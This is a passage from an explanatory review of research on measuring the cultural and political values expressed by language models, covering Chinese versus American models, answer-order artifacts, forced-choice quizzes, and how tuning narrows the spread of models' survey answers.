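Most of the models in the early studies came from American companies, so their lean could have come from American developers. Chinese models can help test this, especially since the Chinese government requires them to embody socialist values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, with ten from American companies.

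They used two questionnaires. The first consisted of 19 World Values Survey questions, which ask people to rate how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty are on a scale from 1 to 10. The human answers came from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. The second was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how well 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity describe them. Its human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. Each model answered both questionnaires 20 times, and the researchers averaged its ratings.

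They then standardized each respondent's ratings to a mean of zero and calculated the cosine similarity between each model's ratings and each person's, which for standardized ratings equals the correlation coefficient. It is 1 if two respondents have the same relative priorities and 0 if their priorities are unrelated, and it isn't affected by a habit of choosing high or low numbers.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Chinese respondents was about 0.30 lower than to Americans. The gap was nearly as large for the Chinese models (about 0.29) as for the American ones (0.32). On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, there was no detectable difference between the two groups of models. These gaps appeared even though the models answered in Chinese for the comparison with Chinese people. Telling the models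 that they were Chinese helped only slightly.

The main World Values Survey comparison covered eight Chinese models and seven American ones. It excluded five others, including GPT-4o and Baidu's Ernie 4.5, because they refused to answer some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable.

On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the models and the Americans rated the statements about care much higher than the Chinese participants did, and the gap shrank by about a third when the researchers removed those statements. On the World Values Survey, the models and the Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable, and corporal punishment and claiming benefits illegally less justifiable. No single question accounted for more than about a tenth of that gap. On average, the Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did. These comparisons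 don't show whether such answers are better. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) test models' answers against human rights principles as well as against WEIRD countries.

The comparison included only the United States and China, so a model that answered like a Swede would probably still look American. Some of the models' apparent closeness to Americans may also come from how the two groups use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, since even the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. However, Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 models leaned towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did.

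An earlier comparison by Xuelin Liu and others (2024) gave a different result. According to Haslett and colleagues, it found that two American models expressed individualist values and two Chinese models expressed collectivist ones. But its only human participants were 30 Chinese university students, whom Liu's team treated as stand-ins for Westerners.

### Shared text and shared tuning data

The training data of these models is secret, so Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about why Chinese models answer like Americans. Companies in both countries may train their models on much the same web pages. About half of the text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, is in English.

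Another possible explanation is that Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones, which is called distillation. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this, and there are anecdotes of a DeepSeek model identifying itself as GPT-4. A Chinese model could then pick up values from American tuning without any American annotators. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for where the American models' values came from.

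Haslett and colleagues also point to the common practice of tuning models to be "harmless" as a possible explanation. Avoiding harm is close to the care foundation in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, where the models differed most from Chinese participants. This explanation works less well for questions about casual sex, unless the definition of harm used in tuning already reflects liberal views.

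Base models could help separate these explanations. If English web text is responsible, Chinese base models should already answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. If the lean comes from distillation during tuning, it should be weak or absent in the base models and stronger after tuning. The test would be less clear if developers had mixed other models' output into the pretraining text.

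Even without such a test, the study is evidence against the idea that a model takes on the values of the country where it was made. Developers can still control particular answers. In The Economist's comparison, the DeepSeek model strongly disagreed that Taiwan is independent, as one would expect from a model made under Chinese rules. A government can apparently get the answer it wants on Taiwan without making the model's answers about divorce more typical of China.

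### Western, or like nobody?

All of these studies can show which population a model is closest to, but some population will always be closest, however strange the model's answers are. In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) argue that models don't consistently resemble any social group. They found that a model's answers on each topic were strongly biased and varied little, and that the direction of the bias changed randomly from one topic to the next, a pattern they call "machine bias". The paper's preprint contrasts this with the views that models represent people well and that they favor particular social groups.

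There is good evidence that models' answers vary less than people's. On the question about democracy and the economy, Anthropic's model put nearly all its probability on one answer, while Americans were divided. Qi and colleagues chose an older model partly because newer ones such as GPT-4 tended to give extreme probabilities. Answers this concentrated don't resemble the distribution in any country, Western or otherwise.

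Some model answers don't match even average Western opinion. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of both Americans and Russians called it unacceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of only 0.8% and mostly chose "Depends on the situation".

Atari and colleagues' data also contain evidence for both views. In a principal component analysis of the 262 variables, the GPT model again looked Western on the first two dimensions, which captured 34% of the variation, but it was an outlier on the third and fourth. GPT-4o may therefore not answer other questions as Finns do, even though it is close to Finland on a two-axis map.

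*Synthetic social data* (2025) examined whether one would learn more about a population from a model or from a small, unrepresentative group of people. It compared six models with the World Values Survey and found that the people were usually the better source. Some subgroups of only 3 to 42 people gave significantly more accurate estimates than the models. This may mean that the models have faults beyond overrepresenting certain people, since otherwise one might expect them to do about as well as a skewed human sample.

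People's answers to different questions are also related in ways that a model's may not be. For example, someone who considers God very important is more likely to disapprove of abortion, but a model could match the average answer to both questions without reproducing that relationship. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) proposes a measure of these relationships.

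*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reports a similar finding about personality. The 20,993 people in the study differed from one another mainly in their traits, while the 56 models differed mainly in response bias, such as a tendency to choose high numbers whatever the statement. Five of the models gave the same number for every item. This shows that models can have answering habits that are rare in people, though it isn't direct evidence about values.

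The claim that the bias changes randomly between topics is harder to accept in full. If the bias had no overall direction, the GPT model's similarity to nations shouldn't have fallen so regularly with their cultural distance from the United States. Atari and colleagues also found similar patterns when they repeated their analysis on six separate groups of questions, including trust, happiness and economic values, with the closest match to WEIRD countries on politics. Qi and colleagues designed their study with Boelaert and colleagues' argument in mind and still found that the model matched rich and Western countries better.

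A weak but consistent lean could produce both results. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model errs in the Western direction on 60% of questions and in the other direction on 40%. In a set of ten questions, Western errors would fail to form a majority more than a third of the time, so the bias would often seem to change direction between topics. Over 262 questions, there would be about 157 Western errors and 105 others. If the questions were independent and the model were equally likely to err in either direction, a split that uneven would occur only about once in a thousand surveys. Survey questions are related, so the real odds would be less extreme, but a lean that is hard to see on one topic can still be clear across a whole survey.

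The evidence suggests that models lean Western, in that their answers are closest to those of people in Western countries. Machine bias better describes how badly they match even those people. More text from Jordan or Ethiopia might move a model's typical answer towards those countries, but if tuning then concentrates the model's probability on one answer, it still won't reflect the disagreements among Jordanians or Ethiopians.

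## What a model's survey answers can and cannot show

All the surveys so far rely on a model choosing an option because of what the option means. A model may instead choose it because it comes first, because it is labeled A, or because of a word elsewhere in the prompt. Researchers can test for this by changing details that shouldn't matter and checking whether the answers change.

### Option order and labels

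In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, on facts such as a person's sex, income and health insurance. A model has none of these, but its answers can be compared with those of about 3.2 million people to see whether they reflect the population. People's answers are split almost evenly on sex and very unevenly on whether they have given birth in the past year, but the base models' answers were about equally spread out on both questions.

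To find out why, the researchers showed each question with its options in many different orders, while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. A model that responded only to the meaning of the options would choose each letter equally often. The researchers define A-bias as the average probability of choosing "A" minus 1/k, where k is the number of options, so a model that always chooses "A" on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.5. All the models had a substantial A-bias, about as strong in tuned models as in base models. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could change the responses of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from mostly male to mostly female.

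Averaging over all orders of the answer choices cancels out a preference for one letter. After this correction, the base models' answers were close to an even spread on every question. Tuned models' answers varied more, but they were still closer to an even spread than to the American population's answers. GPT-4's answers were the most like people's, but they were closer to people's than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

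A model that always chooses "A" will appear split 50/50 once researchers average over both orders of a two-option question, so an even average doesn't mean the model was undecided. Shuffling the options removes this bias from the average, but researchers also need to check whether the model picked the same answer in each order.

People's answers depend on the form of a question too. People tend to agree with statements, for example, and to favor options near the top of a written list. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether nine models react the same way. They made 2,578 pairs of questions from Pew surveys. In some pairs, the second version had a change that usually sways people, such as a leading phrase or reversed options. In others, it had scrambled letters ("do you tihnk sicence has made life eaiser"), which don't normally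 affect people's answers.

In one study, no model reproduced all five human biases tested, and scrambled letters or typos significantly changed every model's answers. The chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 were generally less sensitive than the base versions to leading wording, but more sensitive to typos. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* describes a later study that did find human-like biases in models' answers to the World Values Survey, so the results may depend on the models and the wording.

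These effects can be large. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the options moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers dealt with this by reversing the options in half of their samples.

### How flat answers resemble a divided group

Nearly even answers create a problem for any study that asks which group a model resembles. Suppose a survey asks how important religion is. Villagers mostly agree with one another, while students are divided. Model F answers at random, and Model L leans somewhat towards "Very", as the villagers do. (The groups and figures are invented.)

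| | Very | Rather | Not very | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Students | 20% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Model F | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Model L | 35% | 25% | 20% | 20% |

Turning Model F's answers into the students' means moving 5% of them three steps, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.15 and the alignment score is 1 − 0.15/3 = 0.95. The distance to the villagers' answers is 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 1.05, which gives a score of 0.65. Model F would have given the same answers to a question about tea, so its higher score with the students does not show that it absorbed their views, for example from their writing online.

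The problem also affects models that do lean one way. Model L leans towards religion and the students lean away from it, yet it scores 0.87 for the students and 0.73 for the villagers. The villagers agree so strongly that a model that leans only weakly is far from them.

One remedy is to subtract the score that an even spread of answers would get, which is 0.95 for the students and 0.65 for the villagers. Model F then scores zero for both groups. Model L scores −0.08 for the students and +0.08 for the villagers, so its answers match the students' worse than an even spread would and the villagers' better.

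Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this artifact in real surveys. On the Pew questions in OpinionQA, the groups that base models had seemed to resemble most gave the most even answers in their categories: people on low incomes for income, moderates for ideology, and Protestants and Catholics for religion. People aged 65 and over and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, gave the least even answers for age and marital status. The apparent match with low-income Americans therefore need not reflect who writes on the web. Alignment also rose with the evenness of people's answers in the cross-country surveys that Durmus and colleagues used.

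Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift of OpenAI's tuned models towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans could also be an artifact. This is less convincing, because text-davinci-003's answers were far from evenly spread and Santurkar and colleagues' main results held when they shuffled the options. Three of the larger tuned models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested also did not fit the pattern when the options were in their original order.

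Some newer models have the opposite problem. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a six-item questionnaire without describing a person for it to imitate. The model put 60% of its answers on the midpoint and never used two of the five options. Its answers had an average entropy of 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people. A model like this will tend to look closest to whichever group is most moderate.

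*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports a similar problem with models' portrayals of different countries. Nearly all the portrayals were close to the middle of the scale, so a country that really is near the middle would seem well represented whatever the model had learned about it. Subtracting the score for an even spread won't necessarily correct this, and the researchers also took into account how far each portrayal differed from the global average.

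### Dropping the forced choice

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that gave the test to language models. Ten of those studies used prompts meant to force the model to pick an option.

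Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction and tested ten tuned models. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. The highest rate of valid answers was 76%, from a version of Mistral 7B. In a sample of the invalid responses, 63% argued both sides and 6% were refusals. Forcing a choice can therefore produce a political position that a model wouldn't normally express.

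The researchers then forced two of the models to choose an answer, using ten nearly identical phrasings of the prompt. Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 to 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Rewording could move each model further across the test's political map than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten phrasings.

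Finally, the researchers had the two models argue a clear position in a blog post, a podcast or a similar format. GPT-4 sorted the texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and its labels matched those of human annotators on at least 99% of the texts the annotators checked. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in its writing, and no statement changed in the other direction. This looks more like a habit of agreeing with questionnaires, or of disagreeing in essays, than a change in political views, although most of the changes on economic statements were towards the right.

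The prompt also affects the positions models take when they write freely. When the writing task changed, Mistral switched sides on 10 statements and GPT-3.5 on 13.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites earlier research by Rozado in which models leaned in the same direction on different questionnaires. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models' average answers to the official statements and to paraphrases correlated at 0.92 to 0.94. But a 2.1-point gap between GPT-3.5's economic scores in two languages disappeared with the paraphrased version. Averaging over many statements and wordings helps establish a general lean, but a small difference between languages or models may come from a few phrases.

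### Unstable cultural scores

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, ran similar tests on cultural scores. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, varying the order of the options and whether the model had to answer with a number or the option's text. These format changes often had a larger effect than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

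This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. At a temperature of zero, a one-step move on a four-point scale changes a model's answer by 0.33, while a country's average shifts much less when some of its people change their answers.

Khan and colleagues also had the models judge cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Making the model explain its reasoning before giving a rating significantly changed its preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. Casting it as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also significantly changed its preferences on three dimensions, though not the same three.

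Khan and colleagues' clearest example shows how a missing option can affect a model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier used forced choices to conclude that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences with a four-point scale, but when they added "No preference" as a midpoint, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. The forced ranking could still matter if someone used the model to allocate scarce medicine, but it's weak evidence of what the model would do when it could treat everyone equally.

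They also found that one or two cultural dimensions were a poor guide to how countries group together on all six. The same was true of the human data, so this is a problem with small surveys in general.

### From survey answers to advice

Even if a model's survey answers are stable, its behavior might not match them when someone asks for help. Economists call the preferences that people report "stated" and those that their choices show "revealed", and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research that found that the two diverge substantially in models. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a values questionnaire with choices in concrete scenarios, and found only a weak correspondence in both humans and models.

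*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 with both survey questions and requests for advice. (The constitution is the set of written principles that Anthropic uses in training.) The study used 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen because countries disagree about them. For the question about whether homosexuality is justifiable, for example, the request for advice came from a parent whose 19-year-old son had just come out. The grandparents wanted the parent to tell him it was wrong.

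Claude's survey answers correlated best with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, and worst with Libya's (0.28). The United States ranked 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's answer was outside the range of the 90 national averages. For instance, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02.

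That result is less strange than it sounds, because a national average can reach 10 only if everyone answers 10. Any person who answers 10 is therefore also above every country's average. Claude's answers differ from a country's partly because they barely vary. It gave the same answer in all five runs on 40 of the 47 questions.

Claude also estimated where each piece of advice fell on the original survey scale, and a human who checked 40 of these ratings never differed by more than one point. Most of the advice (61%) presented several views and leaned towards one, and another 30% was directive. Less than 4% deferred to the user's own culture or values. Naming the user's country in the request hardly changed where the advice fell on the scale. Pourdavood concludes that the same values appear in the survey answers and the advice, but the comparison with Germany and the other countries uses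 only the survey answers.

Removing the instruction to pick an option had a milder effect here than in Röttger and colleagues' tests. Claude declined to answer 44% of the time, up from 15%, but on the 33 questions it answered both with and without the instruction, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.98.

Despite its title, the study can't show that Claude's constitution caused these values, because other companies' models lean in a similar direction without having been trained on it.

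### Everyday choices and real conversations

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues (2025) studied choices in which nobody mentions values. They gave 30 tasks to 100 American crowdworkers and had six models do each task 100 times. All six models differed significantly from the people on 21 of the tasks. The table shows how often people and models chose the more expensive option in three of the tasks.

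| More expensive option | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit from a farmers' market instead of a chain store | 76% | Claude 100%, the others 5% or less |
| The flight with the lowest emissions | 28% | Claude and Llama 3 about 50%, the others 0–17% |
| A shop that doesn't sell customers' data | 70% | All six 100% |

It would be hard to predict these choices from opinion surveys. Four of the six models chose the greener flight less often than people do and two chose it more often, which one might not expect if most chatbots are to the left of the American public. Changing the order of the options affected the models' choices here too, but no order made them match people's.

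A significant difference doesn't always mean that models and people have different priorities. On privacy, the models always chose what most people chose, and the results differed because some people chose otherwise. The crowdworkers also weren't spending their own money, so they may have been more generous to farmers than they usually are.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, sampled 700,000 real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies relied heavily on interpretation. A Claude model then labeled the values in each reply, counting any normative consideration that seemed to influence the reply. This produced 3,307 different labels. The most common were helpfulness and professionalism (23% of conversations each), transparency and clarity (17% each), and thoroughness (14%).

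None of these is a position on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The values also varied with the conversation. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude supported users' values more often than it resisted them (about 43% compared with 5%), so its replies depend partly on those values.

These labels may hide cultural differences. Advice to set healthy boundaries with a parent could conflict with some people's idea of family duty, and the label doesn't show whose idea of "healthy" the reply used. The study also didn't compare Claude's replies with those of people in different countries, so it can't show whose values Claude's replies most resemble.

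### Which survey findings survive

The finding that the base models resemble moderate and low-income Americans is the weakest of the earlier findings, because models that answered almost at random would show the same pattern.

The evidence that chatbots lean left is stronger, because the lean appears with different wordings and in Rozado's analysis of models' writing as well as in quizzes. Its exact size is much less certain, and different wording could easily erase a gap as small as the one between German and English in the German voting test.

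*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested 12 models and again found them clustered towards the Western, self-expressive part of the cultural map. But in 42% of the model–question pairs, the measurement noise was larger than the differences between models. A model's general region on the map is therefore more trustworthy than its exact position, such as GPT-4o's closeness to Finland.

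Random answering is also unlikely to explain the Western lean. Random answers would average near the middle of the scale on every question, so they would be unlikely to match Germany's averages more closely than Libya's, as Claude's answers did.

Survey answers are weaker evidence of how a model will behave. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's values to the setting in which researchers tested them. Claude's survey answers about homosexuality might help predict its advice to the parent of a gay son, since both concern the same issue, but they are much less useful for predicting which flight it would book.

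## Base and tuned models compared: which reflects the spread of opinion

The tuned models in the earlier surveys often gave one answer where people were divided. A base model might reflect that division better, since its training favors matching the share of each opinion in the text. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) hypothesized that current tuning methods can make a model less representative of the range of opinion among internet users, because nothing in those methods rewards matching that range.

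Early evidence supported the view that base models reflect the spread of public opinion better than tuned ones. OpenAI's base model davinci matched the American public more closely than its tuned successor, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* found the same pattern in other models on GlobalOpinionQA. The average Jensen–Shannon distance from Americans' answers was 0.37 for the base version of Llama 2 13B and 0.53 for the tuned version. For Google's Gemma 7B it was 0.36 and 0.52. The gaps were similar for Japan and Germany. However, base models often spread their probability almost evenly across the answer options, which brings them close to any public whose opinions are divided.

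A model could be called representative because its average answer is close to the public's, because its answers are as divided as the public's, or because it reproduces the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans. A model can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. If half of the public chose 1 on a five-point scale and half chose 5, a model that always chose 3 would match the public's average exactly but show none of its disagreement.

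### Emulation and estimation

Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that earlier studies reached conflicting results partly because they mixed up two tasks. In emulation, a model answers many times as an individual participant, and the answers together form a distribution of opinion. In estimation, the model states the percentages directly. Estimation is enough for finding out how many Americans think the economic system is unfair, but simulating a town meeting requires emulation, because the simulated residents have to disagree with one another.

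The study compared base and tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and of the 7B and 32B sizes of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. It used 59 questions, each with four options, from a September 2019 Pew survey about economic inequality. The models answered first with no group specified, then separately as Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes. For the base models, the researchers added the group to the interview transcript, for example by having the participant say "I am a Democrat" just before the survey question. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 1.5 to make their answers more varied.

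The table shows the average error over the seven conditions, as total variation distance (TV) and Wasserstein distance (W). Lower is better.

| Model | Emulation, TV | Emulation, W | Estimation, TV | Estimation, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
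| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 32B, tuned | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (tuned) | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Even spread over the options | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The base models were better emulators in all three pairs and under all seven conditions. The tuned models were better estimators in the two larger pairs, while the two models in the 7B pair were about equal. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tuning brought the percentages stated by another small model, OLMo 2 7B, closer to people's answers on the World Values Survey but further from them on OpinionQA.

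Tuned models stating percentages have the lowest errors in the table, which makes them the best source for the public's average opinion. The gap between two averages can never be larger than the Wasserstein distance between the distributions, so the average opinion in Claude Opus 4.6's estimates is within about 0.27 of a step of Pew's figure on a four-option scale. None of the base models came that close by either method.

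Tuned models' estimates of the percentage of people who would choose each option are better than their direct answers, mainly because the estimates are more spread out. Liu and colleagues asked three tuned models to answer as people from each of 66 countries and regions. The option with the highest stated percentage was about as close to the population's most common answer as the option with the highest token probability. But the stated percentages matched the full distribution of people's answers much better. People's answers had an average entropy of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean more evenly spread answers. The models' token probabilities had entropies of 0.17 to 0.51, and their stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87. The stated percentages slightly exaggerated how divided people are, but the token probabilities understated it by much more.

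### One answer where people would differ

The tuned models emulate people poorly largely because of mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time even though people's answers would differ. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, the tuned models' free-text answers to the same question had 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases in common as the base models' answers did, even at the higher temperature.

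Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured the collapse more directly in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They gave GPT-4o 100 questions from OpinionQA and 100 personas, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. They repeated the request 50 times for each of 100 combinations of a persona and a question, and in 57% of them GPT-4o gave the same answer every time.

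A real person would probably repeat the same answer too. But a persona made of six traits fits many Americans, who disagree with one another, and GPT-4o answers as if they were all one person. The total variation distance between the combined answers of the 100 personas and the public's answers was 0.46. When the researchers asked the model directly for the public's percentages, the distance fell to 0.22. Matching the personas to people who had taken the survey didn't help.

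Raising the temperature can't do much about this. In one test, the researchers told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it chose A in all 200 attempts. On some such tasks, its top answer was over a million times as likely as the next (a difference of more than 14 in log probability). Recovering a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows a maximum of 2. Varying the prompt helped more. When Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona, the distance from the public's answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36.

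OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's base model, so the researchers used smaller models to find out whether tuning was responsible. They gave base and tuned versions of three models five artificial tasks, such as flipping a fair coin or following a 70/30 split. The average total variation distance from the target was higher in the tuned versions, rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. In OLMo 2, the error grew at every stage of tuning, from 0.24 to 0.44. More training doesn't necessarily increase the error, since a version of Qwen2.5 given much more predictive training, mostly for coding, did about as well as the original base model.

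The base models weren't good at these tasks either, and all of them failed the two that called for an uneven split over five options. Results on dice and coins also may not apply to opinions. But the same collapse appears in both surveys and artificial tasks, which suggests that tuning narrows models' answers in general, not only on sensitive topics.

### Why tuning narrows the answers

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain how this can happen even when the people giving feedback have only a slight preference. A common form of tuning gives the model a reward for each answer and a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best possible result is

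π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β r(y))

where π_base(y) is the base model's probability for answer y, r(y) is the reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a base model gives "agree" 60% and "disagree" 40%, and "agree" earns 0.1 more reward. With β = 10, "agree" rises to about 80%. With β = 50, it rises to 99.6%. Nobody needs to dislike the minority's answer for it to disappear.

Tuning on demonstrations can have the same effect without any reward. If the training examples contain one target answer to each question, training loss is lowest when the model gives that answer all the probability.

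A tuned model's favored answer is often one that the base model already leaned towards. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared Olmo 3.1 32B with 105 other models on 96 prompts. The base version gave the other models' most common answer 23% of the time, and this rose to 54% after the first stage of tuning. Part of the rise came from the model learning to answer the question at all. But among only the other models' top answers in each category, the base version already ranked the most common one first in 68% of categories. This share didn't change with tuning, which mainly made the model choose its first preference more often.

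Narrowing can also affect how well a model represents people who disagree with its default view. Dierking and colleagues tuned models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. With enough training, the models favored that side by default and became worse at answering from the other side when told to. Often they could no longer identify the answer the other side would give. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment shows that tuning can have these effects, but not that it has had them in any particular chatbot.

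### Spread and accuracy in twelve countries

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested how much of people's disagreement a model reproduces outside the United States, using six World Values Survey questions and 10,000 respondent-question pairs from 12 countries. Each prompt described a real respondent's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook in about 60 words, and the model predicted that person's answer. For each country, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers do.

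The main comparison was between the base model Llama 3.1 70B and Tulu 3, a series of models tuned from it. WEIRD countries here are Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States.

| | Correct predictions | Spread, all countries | Spread, WEIRD | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 after the first tuning stage | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
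| Tulu 3 after the last tuning stage | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The first stage of tuning removed half of the spread and made the predictions barely more accurate. It also created a gap between countries that the base model didn't have. The tuned model made Nigerians and Indonesians seem much more alike than Germans or Americans, even though it was given descriptions of individual people. This gap was at most 0.08 in most versions of a small Qwen model, so tuning doesn't always produce it.

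Further tuning on survey answers raised accuracy to 57.9%, but the predictions for Nigeria had only 11% of the spread of the real answers. The tuned model predicted that every respondent in every country would say it is "never" justifiable for a man to beat his wife. GPT-4o's predictions showed no spread on this question either. Kenyans' actual answers averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10. Predicting "never" for every Kenyan is therefore wrong, even though many people would be glad if a chatbot gave only that answer as its own opinion.

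The base model's answers were widely spread, but it did not predict individuals' answers well. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would be right 52.6% of the time, slightly more often than the base model. Ziaei also took only each model's most likely answer, and calculated that the best possible predictor using these descriptions would keep about 31% of the human spread. Most of the base model's spread therefore probably came from errors about individual respondents. Its predictions were still the closest of all 16 models' to the distribution of people's real answers, measured by Wasserstein distance. Base models preserve more disagreement than tuned models, but a realistic amount of disagreement doesn't show that a model can predict who disagrees with whom.

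### Questions on which people agree

The studies so far cover only a few surveys and models. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets and tested 45 models. The datasets include opinion surveys from Africa, Europe and Latin America, but also moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries and ratings of jokes. Their score is based on total variation distance:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even spread))

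A perfect match scores 100 and an even spread scores 0. In practice, the calculation divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people are evenly split. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9.

Tuning usually raised the scores of large models. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 1.2 to 16.6 and Qwen2.5 72B from 13.3 to 27.6. The smaller OLMo 2 7B fell from 2.6 to −21.4.

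Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions with a near-consensus. The benefit shrank steadily as questions became more divisive and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8 (again on a scale from 0 to 1), which is a split of about 76/24 on a yes-or-no question. Above that level, the base models did better. Answers to the World Values Survey have an average entropy of 0.77, so a typical question about values is close to the point where tuning makes no difference.

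Hu and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate two opposing effects of tuning. Tuning lowered the entropy of the models' predictions by 0.11 on average, and this drop was associated with a 1.74-point decrease in score. With entropy held constant, tuning raised scores by 6.46 points, which the researchers attribute to the tuned models following instructions and descriptions of people better. The net gain was 4.72 points.

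These figures need some care because the researchers measured base models by their token probabilities (emulation) and tuned models by the percentages they stated (estimation). They had a good reason, since every tuned model they checked did much worse on token probabilities, often scoring far below zero. But some of the 6.46 points may come from the switch to stated percentages. The 1.74-point loss probably understates how much tuning narrows a model's ordinary answers, because stated percentages are more spread out than those answers.

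The base models' advantage on divisive questions may also come partly from spreading their answers more evenly, since under this scoring method an even spread scores above zero on the most divisive questions in a dataset. The tuned models' advantage near a consensus is more informative, because a model can't score well there without identifying the consensus answer.

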